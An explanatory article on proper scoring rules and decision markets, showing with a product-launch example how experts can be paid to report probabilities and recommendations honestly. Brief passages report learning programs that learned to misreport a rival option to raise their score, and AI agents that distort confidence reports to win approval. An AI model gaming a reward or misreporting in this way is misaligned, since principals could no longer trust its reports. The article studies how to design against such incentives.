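# Proper scoring rules for honest expert recommendations and evidence reports

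## Paying an expert to be honest about probabilities

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the event by turning the forecast and the outcome into a number, which can set a forecaster's pay or serve as the training signal for a machine-learning model. The rule is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to state the probabilities they believe. Much of the early work came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, and so were "playing the system". The same problem can arise whenever one person has to act on what another knows, including when the second person also recommends what to do.

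### A launch decision

Take a firm whose director must either launch a product this spring or delay it for a year. Before she decides, she will privately see the result of a reliability test, pass or fail. She has no good idea how likely a pass is or how either choice would turn out, so she hires an expert who does. He thinks the product has a 70% chance of passing. He also has beliefs about the profit, which for simplicity can be large (10 million dollars), modest (5 million) or nil:

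| Test result | Action | Large profit | Modest profit | No profit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Launch | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Pass | Delay | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Fail | Launch | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Fail | Delay | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.4 |

The director is the principal, the person or institution that makes the decision and scores the expert. The expert may be a human or an AI system. Launching and delaying are the actions, and the three profit levels are the outcomes. Utility is a number for how much the principal values an outcome, here 1 for a large profit, 0.5 for a modest one and 0 for none. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Launching after a pass has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. Given the expert's beliefs, the director should launch if the product passes and delay if it fails.

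The set-up follows *Decision Scoring Rules*, in which Oesterheld and Conitzer also start from a firm with a strategic decision to make and a better-informed consultant. They use the term "evidence variable" for what the principal observes before acting, which here is the test result. They also call the principal "she" and the expert "he".

The profit can wait. Suppose for now that the director wants only one number from the expert, the probability of a pass.

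### Scores that make honesty pay

Wu (2025) lays out the timeline in *Trustworthy AI*. The principal announces the scoring rule, the forecaster reports, the facts come in, and the forecaster receives his score. Because the rule comes first, the forecaster knows exactly how his pay will depend on his report before he makes it.

An expert has an incentive to exaggerate if he is paid the probability he gave to whatever happened. Neyman (2024) uses this scheme in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to show how an intuitive payment goes wrong. Suppose the expert believes the product has a 70% chance of passing. If he says so, he gets 0.7 if it passes and 0.3 if it fails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If he instead claims to be certain it will pass, he gets 1 if it passes and nothing if it fails, for an average of 0.70. He has the same incentive to exaggerate any belief other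 than an even chance or complete certainty.

The director needs a rule with a better guarantee. An expert's expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by his own probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if, whatever the expert believes, no dishonest report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. (Some writers, including Neyman, use "proper" to mean strictly proper.) *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat fee of five dollars is proper, but it gives the expert no incentive to be honest because he earns the same whatever he reports.

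The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule. In its reward form the score is twice the probability that the expert gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities he stated. With only two possible results and a stated probability r of a pass, this comes to

- 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the product passes,
- 1 − 2r² if it fails.

An expert who believes the probability is 70% weights the first line by 0.7 and the second by 0.3. The sum simplifies to 0.58 − 2(r − 0.7)². The squared term is zero when r is 0.7 and lowers the total at every other value, so he does best by reporting 70%.

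Brier wrote the score as a penalty that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The reward above is 1 minus that penalty. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change which report is best for the expert. So a director who doesn't want her expert to owe money after a bad forecast can add 1 to the Brier reward, which then runs from 0 to 2, and pay a thousand dollars a point.

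The logarithmic rule is the other standard choice. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened. With a belief of 70% the expected score is 0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero again gives r = 0.7. The table compares the expected scores under the three rules of an expert who believes 70%:

| He reports | Stated probability as pay | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
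|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | minus infinity |

An honest expert expects a payment of 0.58 under both the naive scheme and the Brier rule. The schemes differ only in the payment an expert can expect from misreporting.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly at extreme probabilities. Suppose the expert gives the product a 99% chance of passing and it fails. His Brier score is −0.96, and it would have been about −1.00 if he had said 99.9%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same change lowers his score from −4.6 to −6.9. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a principal who cares about distinguishing very small probabilities from tiny ones. Its drawback is that the expert's possible loss is unlimited, which is awkward if the score is paid in money. Chen and colleagues leave the rule out of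 their formal definition for the related reason that a score of minus infinity complicates the mathematics.

### The curve behind every proper score

Many rules besides these two are proper, and one theorem describes them all. It starts from the curve G(q), the expected score of an honest expert whose belief is q. For the Brier rule and a pass-or-fail test, G(q) = q² + (1 − q)². This is 1 when the expert is certain either way, 0.5 when he thinks the chances are even, and 0.58 when his belief is 70%.

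That curve is U-shaped, and under any proper rule the corresponding curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never dips below it. An expert who reports 90%, for example, faces two fixed payments, one for a pass and one for a fail. His expected score is a weighted average of the two, so it forms a straight line when plotted against his true belief. Every other report also gives a straight line. Under a proper rule, no line is higher at the expert's actual belief than the honest report's line, so G follows the top edge of all the lines, which can only bend upwards. Wu draws the same picture for a decision-maker who picks the best of several actions at each belief, and shows that proper scores and the payoffs of such decision-makers are mathematically the same thing.

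The theorem says that this works in reverse too. Take any convex function G, and the following rule is proper:

S(r, ω) = G(r) + G′(r) · (δ(ω) − r)

Here r is the report, ω is what happened, δ(ω) is the forecast that puts all its probability on ω, and G′(r) is the slope of G at r (or its gradient, with more than two possible results). The payment is the height of the tangent to the curve at the reported probability, measured at the end of the scale that matches what happened. For the Brier curve at 70%, the height is 0.58 and the slope is 0.8. The tangent reaches 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 at the "pass" end and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 at the "fail" end, which are the payments that the formulas in the previous section give for a report of 70%.

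The tangent also shows how much the expert loses by lying. If he believes 70% and says 100%, his expected score is the height at 70% of the tangent drawn at 100%. That is 0.40, which is 0.18 less than the 0.58 he would expect from telling the truth. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so lying never raises his expected score. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and every lie lowers his expected score. If his belief lies on a straight stretch, all the reports on that stretch share a tangent and give him the same expected score. This happens with the rule that pays 1 if the result he called likelier occurs and 0 if not. An expert who believes 70% expects 0.7 whether he says 70% or 95%, so the director learns only which result he thinks is likelier.

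McCarthy found the characterisation in 1956 for events with finitely many possible results, and Savage developed it in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's version in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* extended it to general spaces of outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts this history.

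Because an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of his probability, he expects a higher score when he faces a near-certainty than when he faces a coin toss, even if he is equally honest and skilled in both cases. Extra information also raises his expected score on average. Suppose our expert, now at 70%, is about to read an engineer's memo that will move him to 90% or to 50%, with equal chances. His expected Brier score is 0.58 without the memo. After he reads it, his expected score will be 0.82 or 0.50, which averages 0.66. A strictly proper rule therefore gives him a reason to read the memo as well as a reason to report what he makes of it.

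Any strictly convex curve will do, so the principal still has to choose one. Gneiting and Raftery connect this choice to simple decisions such as "take the precaution if the probability exceeds some threshold", where the threshold depends on what the precaution costs. A proper rule for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighting of these thresholds. The Brier rule weights them all equally, while the logarithmic rule puts far more weight near 0 and 1, which is consistent with its harsh penalties there. If the director knew that only forecasts around 60% could change her mind, she could in principle choose a curve that bends most sharply around 60%.

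### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People often say they want an expert to be calibrated, but the word has two senses, and an expert can meet one without the other. It can mean that the probability stated in a single report equals the expert's own, which is honesty and is what a strictly proper score secures. It can also mean that the probabilities stated across a series of reports match the observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the usual example: of all the events to which the forecaster assigned 30%, about 30% should happen in the long run.

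An expert can be calibrated in the first sense but not in the second. He may honestly say 70% before each of a hundred tests and be surprised to see only forty passes, because his beliefs were wrong. Dawid proves that a forecaster who gets regular feedback, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be practically certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid treats this result as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of himself, and real forecasts are seldom perfectly calibrated.

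An expert can also be calibrated over a series of forecasts and tell the principal very little. If 30% of days are rainy, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. Brier compared this kind of constant forecast with ten actual forecasts, from a period in which it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Gneiting and Raftery would say the constant forecast lacks sharpness, the concentration of probability on particular outcomes. A proper score depends on both calibration and sharpness.

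For this reason it is a mistake to pay experts for calibration alone, at least as it has usually been measured. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider a common measure that groups forecasts by their stated value and averages the gaps between that value and the observed frequency. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports every probability exactly never uses the same number twice, so each group contains a single event, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and his error is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Hartline and colleagues show that, under every calibration measure known before their paper, a forecaster who replaces all his forecasts with their average never increases his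 error, whatever the outcomes.

They also construct a measure without this flaw for forecasts assessed as a batch. It cuts the probability scale in two at a random point, adds up forecast minus result on each side, squares the two sums, and averages over all possible cuts. Honest probabilities give the lowest expected error. For paying an expert, though, the ordinary squared error of the Brier rule already makes honesty optimal. It isn't a measure of calibration, because it stays well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster if the events are hard to predict.

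### What the basic theory assumes

All of this assumes that the expert already has his beliefs and wants the highest expected score. It also assumes that he is risk neutral, meaning that a certain score of 0.58 and a gamble that averages 0.58 are equally good to him. Finally, it assumes that he has no stake in the event or in what anyone does about it, which would exclude an expert who held shares in a rival firm. Boutilier (2011) notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that standard models take the expert to care only about the score his forecast will bring.

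The last assumption is that the expert cannot affect the event he is forecasting. This is reasonable for the reliability test, since the product will pass or fail whatever number he gives the director. It does not hold for advice, because if she follows his recommendation, what he says determines whether she sees the profit from launching or the profit from delaying.

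## Why rewarding accurate forecasts can corrupt a recommendation

Suppose the director asks the expert how likely each of her options is to succeed, chooses the one he rates highest and scores his forecast for it. She can't score his forecasts for the other options, because she never finds out how they would have turned out. Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this arrangement can give him a reason to steer her towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict, even if the option is bad.

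In their example the expert believes that action A has a 50% chance of success and action B a 25% chance. His score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. This is the logarithmic rule in different units, so it is strictly proper for an ordinary forecast. If he reports both chances honestly, the principal takes A and he expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.699. If he says that A has only a 10% chance and tells the truth about B, she takes B, and he expects

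1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

His forecast for B is honest, and nobody will test what he said about A. He gains about 0.057, and her chance of success falls by half.

The cause is that under every proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the probability he reports. He expects a higher score for forecasting a near-certainty than a coin toss. This does no harm when he can't choose what he forecasts, but an expert who recommends an action can. He could recommend one that is certain to fail, confidently predict the failure, and get the full score of 1.

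### Two impossibility proofs

A decision rule is the way the principal turns reports into a choice of action. It is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same action, as they do when she takes whichever action the expert reports as best. Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper score, however cleverly she designs the payments. The argument compares two experts:

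1. Find two reports that lead to the same action and differ only in what they say about the actions not taken. If the principal takes the best-looking action, "A 50%, B 25%" and "A 50%, B 10%" will do, since she takes A either way.
2. Imagine one expert who believes the first report and another who believes the second. They agree about A, and only A's outcome will affect their pay. So they expect the same score as each other from the 25% report, and the same score as each other from the 10% report.
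3. A strictly proper score would have to make the 25% report strictly better for one of them and the 10% report strictly better for the other. That is impossible if they expect the same scores.

Such a pair of reports exists for every deterministic rule with at least two actions. For example, two actions with three possible probabilities each give nine possible reports. If no such pair existed, each action could be chosen for at most three reports, one for each probability stated for that action. The two actions would then cover at most six reports, leaving at least three that lead to no action.

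The principal might accept a weaker condition, because she needs to know how the action she takes will turn out but may not mind if the other forecasts are inaccurate. Othman and Sandholm call a score quasi-strictly proper if it strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and never penalises honesty about the others. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, adjusted the definition to deal with ties. If actions A and B both have a 50% chance of success and the expert reports 40% for A and 50% for B, the principal takes B and the expert loses nothing by misreporting A. Their version allows this.

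Even this weaker standard rules out familiar scores such as the Brier and logarithmic rules. Both are symmetric, meaning that they treat success and failure alike, so a forecast of 80% scores as much when the action succeeds as a forecast of 20% does when it fails. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper when the principal takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. We can show why using h(p), the expected score of an honest expert when the action taken has a chance p of success.

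1. Suppose a symmetric score were quasi-strictly proper. If the expert reports B as hopeless, the principal takes A whatever positive chance he gives it. He then faces an ordinary forecasting problem, so the score must be strictly proper for A, and h must be strictly convex.
2. By symmetry, h(0.1) = h(0.9).
3. By strict convexity, h(0.5) is less than the average of h(0.1) and h(0.9), which is simply h(0.1).
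4. So an expert who gives A a 50% chance and B a 10% chance does better by claiming that A has only a 5% chance. The principal takes B, and he expects h(0.1) instead of h(0.5).

### A score that pays more for better actions

The way out is to make the honest expert's expected score rise with the chance of success. Othman and Sandholm found a simple rule that does this. If the expert reports a chance p for the action taken, he receives

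- 1 − (1 − p)² if the action succeeds,
- −p² if it fails.

If the expert believes the probability is p and reports it honestly, his expected score is p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p². If he reports r instead, his expected score is p² − (p − r)², so misreporting the probability for the action taken lowers it by the square of the error. In the example, he now expects 0.25 from an honest report, which leads to A, and at most 0.0625 from steering the principal to B.

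Othman and Sandholm's rule is half the Brier reward, plus half a point if the action succeeds or minus half a point if it fails. The half-point doesn't depend on the number reported, so it doesn't change the incentive for accuracy. It also gives the expert a stake in the principal's success, because it depends on which action the principal takes.

Chen and Kash showed that this rule is one case of a general theorem about scores for decision rules, which also covers random choice and more than two outcomes. Under the p² rule, an honest expert's expected score follows a convex curve, the largest value of p² among the available actions. Other convex curves suit other principals. One of their examples is a principal who takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50%. The plain Brier rule would be right for this unusual principal, because she and her expert both want predictability.

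Their theorem also applies to outcomes with different utilities. An expert who reports an expected utility of U for the action taken receives 2Uu − U², where u is the resulting utility. For a launch after a passed test, with an expected utility of 0.8, he receives 0.96 for a large profit, 0.16 for a modest one and −0.64 for none. An honest expert expects 0.64, the square of 0.8. If he had talked the director into delaying, he would have expected at most 0.25.

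These scores work only if the principal takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Othman and Sandholm showed that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper score only if the choice switches where the reported chances are equal. Suppose the director prefers launching and will delay only if the expert gives delay a chance of success at least ten points higher. The expert believes the chances are 50% for launching and 55% for delaying. If he reports this, she launches, and his expected score under the p² rule is 0.25. If he instead reports 61% for delaying, she delays, and his expected score is 0.55² − 0.06², or about 0.30.

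### Hanson's decision markets

A principal with several advisers might prefer a prediction market to a single score. In a prediction market, experts bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast. One common design starts with an opening forecast, which each expert in turn may replace with his own. When the result is known, each expert receives his forecast's score minus the score of the forecast he replaced, so he earns money only if his forecast scored better. For an ordinary event, this preserves the incentive for honesty, because his report cannot change the earlier forecast's score.

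In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions. The principal runs one market for each action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels the bets on the others. Hanson didn't analyse the incentives, which turn out to be faulty.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy:

| | Market's chance of profit | Expert's belief |
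|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The expert is the last to trade, and the market uses the Brier rule. He knows that solar is much worse than everyone thinks. If he corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, which has a 1/3 chance of profit, instead of wind, which has a 2/5 chance. His honest solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9 and the forecast he replaced has an expected score of 3/9, so he expects to earn the difference of 2/9.

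The p² rule fixes the problem for one expert but not for a market. In another example from Othman and Sandholm, the market forecasts an 80% chance of success for A and 30% for B, while the last trader believes the chances are 80% and 75%. He can improve only the forecast for B, and he is paid for that only if the principal takes B, so he raises B to 81%. His expected score is 0.559, compared with 0.360 for the forecast he replaced, so he expects to gain about 0.20, whereas an honest report would have earned him nothing. (Chen and Kash give the gain as about 0.15, but the formula yields 0.20.) A later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to correct the forecast, because lowering B to 75% would make the principal take A, whose forecast he hasn't improved, and he would earn nothing.

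Unlike the single expert, a trader is rewarded with the score of his forecast minus the score of the previous forecast, and the amount subtracted depends on which action the principal takes. He therefore wants the principal to take the action on which the market was most wrong.

Chen and Kash considered some partial repairs. An ordinary proper score is enough if traders believe the market will eventually reach the right forecasts whatever they do, but the last few traders have good reason to doubt that. The principal could also drop the subtraction and occasionally pay a randomly selected trader for his own forecast alone. This restores his incentive to correct a mistake, but the cost grows with the number of such offers.

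### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, presents a full remedy. The principal must choose her action at random, with every action having some positive probability, and divide the expert's score by the probability she gave to the action she took. Their 2014 article develops the method for single experts as well as markets.

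Let φ(a) be the probability that she takes action a. Let Q(a, ω) be the expert's belief that a would lead to outcome ω, let P(a) be his reported forecast for a, and let S be any strictly proper score. If she takes a and sees ω, she pays him S(P(a), ω) / φ(a). His expected payment is

Σₐ φ(a) · Σ_ω Q(a, ω) · S(P(a), ω) / φ(a) = Σₐ Σ_ω Q(a, ω) · S(P(a), ω).

The decision maker takes each action a with probability φ(a) and divides the expert's score for it by φ(a), so the two factors cancel in his expected payment. That leaves the payment he would expect if she could try every action and score every forecast. His expected payment no longer depends on which action she prefers, and he does best by forecasting honestly for all of them.

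The energy company could apply this by choosing the better-looking investment with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. If the expert honestly corrects the solar forecast, there is still a 10% chance that the company invests in solar. His expected improvement of 2/9 is then multiplied by ten, so he expects to gain 2/9 overall. If he also claims that wind is hopeless, he still expects to gain 2/9 from solar, but there is now a 10% chance that the company invests in wind and exposes his false forecast. After the same multiplication, he expects to lose 0.32 overall from the wind forecast, which leaves him with an expected net loss of about 0.10.

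Chen and colleagues compare the principal with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be marked. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant weights each one in inverse proportion to that chance, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

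Both parts are necessary, because random choice without the right division can even make matters worse. Chen and Kash examine a principal who takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, using a score that is strictly proper for a single expert. That combination fails in a market. Suppose the market's forecasts for two actions are 80% and 70%, and a trader agrees with them. He should leave them unchanged, but he earns slightly more on average by changing both to 75%, which leaves the principal unable to tell which action is better.

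The need to give every action some chance of being taken, which the literature calls full support, follows from the argument about the two experts. If the principal will never take B, experts who disagree only about B expect the same score from any given report, so no score can make each of them prefer reporting his own beliefs. The proof holds without exception for markets, but not for a single expert, because the decision rule acts directly on his own report. Chen and colleagues show that the exceptions are too rare to be of much use, since any report that leads the principal to rule out an action is arbitrarily close to others that don't.

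The expert doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Since they cancel, he only has to trust that none will be zero and that the principal will divide by the right one. She can set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, and may put almost all the weight on the action she likes best.

### What random choice costs

Giving the poor action a small probability reduces the expected loss from taking it, but increases the payment when the director does take it. Suppose the test result is a pass. Launching then has an expected profit of $8 million and delaying $5 million, so each accidental delay costs the director $3 million on average. Suppose her basic score ranges from 0 to 2 points, with each point worth $1,000.

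| Chance of taking the poor action | Its score is multiplied by | Largest payment to the expert | Expected profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $2 million | $3,000 |

The expert's average pay is the same in every row, but his actual pay depends more and more on chance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the decision rule lets some action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the principal might have to pay. They suggest that she divide the largest payment an action could trigger before the multiplication by her budget, which gives the smallest probability she can assign to that action without risking going over budget. She then gives the remaining probability to the action she prefers. With a largest basic payment of $2,000 and a budget of $50,000, each action needs at least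 4%. A choice between two actions then leaves 96% for the better one, but she can't stay within budget with 26 actions, because their minimum probabilities would add up to 104%.

A harder problem is convincing the experts that the director will follow her random draw. Once the forecasts show her that launching is better, she has every reason to launch regardless of the draw. Chen and colleagues give the case of a manager who has to be willing to hire the slower of two developers, and concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". If the experts suspect that the director will ignore the draw, they have the same incentives to mislead her as if she always took the best-looking action. A later literature survey in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using market forecasts to make real decisions as a hard problem. Alternatively, the director can ask a single expert only for a recommendation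 and pay him a percentage of the profit, which lets her act on his advice every time.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used simple learning programs to test how much harm a principal would suffer if she simply took the best-looking action. The principal had to pick one of two urns, hoping for a good one. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn were red, compared with one third in a bad urn. Each program saw the colour of a ball from one urn, reported a probability for both urns, and gradually adjusted its reports to raise its score. When the principal took the better-looking urn 90% of the time and divided each score by the probability of the choice she had made, the programs learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities. She still did a little worse than an ideal decision-maker, because she took the worse-looking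 urn the other 10% of the time.

When the principal always took the better-looking urn, a program working alone still learned to forecast accurately in most runs. In the others, it learned to understate the rival urn after seeing a red ball, which is the manipulation that the theory predicts. Understating the rival urn after a blue ball would also have raised the score, but only with a much bigger lie. Smaller lies lowered the score, so a program that learned in small steps never found the bigger one. When three programs reported in turn, the first exaggerated both urns and took most of the reward, but the others corrected it, and the final forecasts were accurate. The bad incentive therefore did less damage than one might fear, but these were very limited learners, and a more capable expert might well find the bigger lie.

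*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) treats a problem with AI agents as one of the same kind. An agent may act on its own only if it reports enough confidence, and it earns a reward for the task if it gets approval. The principal can score every report against what happened, but the report also affects the agent's reward through the approval decision, and that is enough to distort what the agent reports.

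### Trading securities

People who use prediction markets usually buy and sell contracts rather than report a probability distribution to be scored. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run a randomised decision market with such contracts. Each security names an action and an outcome. It pays 1/φ if the principal takes that action, which had probability φ, and that outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund. An automated market maker sells the securities and raises a security's price as people buy it. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who moves the prices to a given forecast expects the same profit as an expert who reports that forecast in the scored version.

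However, the scored version puts the risk of a large loss on the trader, while the securities version puts it on the principal. In their numerical example, both actions start with even odds. A trader buys two securities on one outcome of the first action, which moves its price to 88%, and one security on an outcome of the second action, which moves that price to 73%. He pays about 2.05 in total and can't lose more than that. Suppose the principal has only a 1% chance of taking the first action. In the scored version, the same forecast could cost him about 143 if she took that action and the other outcome occurred. In the securities version, she could owe him 200 for his two securities, a net loss to her of about 198.

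She also can't know her greatest possible loss in advance, since traders may buy as many securities as they like. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the securities version is equivalent to the scored version plus a fair lottery ticket, which costs some amount and, with probability φ, pays that amount divided by φ. An outside insurer could take on the lottery risk for the principal by selling equal numbers of securities on every outcome of an action, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. She could then choose the better action more often without facing an unpredictable bill, if someone were willing to insure her.

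### Do conditional prices measure the effect of a decision?

Even if nobody tries to manipulate a decision market, its prices may not show what the principal wants to know, which is what an action would cause. A conditional price estimates how things will go if she takes the action, given whatever else her taking it would reveal. Anders_H raised this objection to futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, in the 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raised it again in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, arguing that such markets can't guide decisions as advertised.

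In one of Dynomight's examples, the chair of Tesla's board is considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better but still expect a lower share price if she fires Musk, because the firing would confirm a rumour that she wants to ruin him and might wreck the company to do it.

Promising to follow the market doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the principal will toss whichever of two coins has the higher price, and a contract on that coin pays a dollar for heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if he expects the truth about it to come out before the market closes. If B turns out to be always heads, its price rises, the principal tosses it and the contract pays a dollar. If B turns out to be always tails,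 the principal cancels the contract and refunds him. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, revealing B's nature a day before the close, and traders bid B far above A before the reveal.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices in such cases are badly biased but disputed how much it matters. The bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before the principal decides. Bailey's final prices were sound because no information remained to be revealed. Hanson proposed that the principal announce the timing of a decision just before she makes it, and let people with inside information trade. If she doesn't know when she will decide, she can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. These precautions seem sensible, but they depend on her learning nothing important after the prices are set, which a principal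 with private evidence would find hard to promise.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts will make traders bid their true beliefs as long as the principal cancels all bets when the price is too low. Traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same returns, so they will pay the same price. This argument closely resembles the proof that every action needs some chance of being chosen, and random choice avoids the problem for the same reason. Hanson and Dynomight both accept that randomising would work, though Dynomight warns that every available fix has drawbacks.

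Wang and Pfeiffer's securities illustrate the correction for the two coins. Suppose the principal waits until the truth about B is known, then tosses the higher-priced coin with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. If B is always heads, she tosses it 90% of the time and each security pays 1/0.9 dollars when she does, an average of one dollar. If B is always tails, the security pays nothing. Before the truth is known, a security on B is therefore worth 59 cents. The same calculation gives 60 cents for A, so the better coin has the higher price.

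## What the expert is asked to report, and what can be rewarded

A principal who doesn't want to choose at random can ask one expert what to do and then do it. In the model of Oesterheld and Conitzer, the expert reports before the principal sees her evidence, so he submits a plan with an action for each thing she might see, rather than a single action. He also submits his forecasts. She then carries out the part of the plan that applies.

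### The form

The report has three parts. The recommendation function lists an action for each possible value of the evidence. The evidence prediction gives the probability of each value. The outcome prediction gives, for each value, the probabilities of the outcomes if she takes the action he recommends for it. In the launch case, an honest expert would fill in the form like this:

| Test result | Evidence prediction | Recommendation | Large profit | Modest profit | No profit |
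|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | Launch | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Fail | 30% | Delay | 0% | 80% | 20% |

He also has beliefs about delaying after a pass and launching after a fail, but the form has no room for them.

If she were willing to show him the test result, he could wait for it and recommend a single action. The longer form suits a director who wants to keep the result confidential until she has acted, or an expert who has to report before anyone runs the test.

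The recommendation gives her a plan, and the evidence prediction gives the probability that she will need each half of it, which would help her decide whether to reserve factory space for the spring. Chen and colleagues want a forecast with the recommendation because the principal may need to prepare for the consequences. The prediction is also the easiest part to reward, because an ordinary proper score works. She can use the numbers on the form to calculate what the whole project is worth. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, or $6.8 million, so she should accept if a rival offers $7 million for the product.

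### Longer and shorter forms

The principal could ask for less than this or much more. The table shows how much the expert must supply in the launch case and in a larger one. Each set of probabilities adds up to 100%, so he can leave out the last number in each.

| What she asks for | Launch case | 10 evidence values, 5 actions, 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 2 choices | 10 choices |
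| Recommendations and their expected utilities | 2 choices, 2 numbers | 10 choices, 10 numbers |
| The same, with an evidence prediction | 2 choices, 3 numbers | 10 choices, 19 numbers |
| The three-part form above | 2 choices, 5 numbers | 10 choices, 199 numbers |
| An evidence prediction and forecasts for every action | 9 numbers | 959 numbers |

A bare recommendation doesn't tell the director whether the best option is any good. Including the expected utilities tells her this and adds little to the report. Forecasts for every action are the most useful, because she can work out a new choice herself if her board forbids a launch or she changes her mind about what a modest profit is worth. To reward these forecasts, though, she has to choose at random or, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes, make two experts compete.

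### What counts as honest

Oesterheld and Conitzer define honesty separately for each part of the form. A recommendation is honest if no other action has a higher expected utility, given the principal's utility function and the expert's beliefs, so the expert can honestly recommend any action that ties for best. An evidence prediction is honest if it matches his own probabilities. An outcome prediction is honest if it matches what he believes would follow from the action he actually recommends.

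An expert can therefore be honest by one of these tests and dishonest by another. If he recommends delaying after a pass but forecasts a 10% chance of a large profit, 80% of a modest one and 10% of none, he is reporting his forecast honestly but not his recommendation.

A proper score can also be strictly proper for only one part of the form. It is strictly proper for a part if every report that is dishonest in that part has a lower expected score than some honest report. Paying the expert in proportion to the principal's utility is strictly proper for the recommendation, since wrongly advising a delay after a pass would cut the project's expected utility from 0.68 to 0.47. But it gives him no reason to get any of the numbers right. The Brier rule, applied to the evidence prediction, is strictly proper for that prediction alone. The principal can create both incentives by adding the two payments.

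For each evidence value, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask the expert to report the probability of that value times the expected utility of the action he recommends for it. They call this the Arrow–Debreu mean, after a type of security that pays only if a particular event occurs. The expert's Arrow–Debreu means are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for a pass and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for a fail. The director can recover the 0.8 by dividing 0.56 by the expert's 70% probability of a pass. A score is strict about the means if any error in reporting them lowers the expert's expected score, except an error about a test result he considers impossible, because he doesn't expect that error to be caught.

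### Why only the expected utility can be rewarded

For the outcome prediction, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper score can reward the expert for honestly reporting the expected utility of his recommended action, but can't strictly reward him for choosing the right forecast among those with the same expected utility. This limit matters only when there are three or more outcomes, because many different forecasts then have the same expected utility. With two outcomes, the expected utility determines both probabilities.

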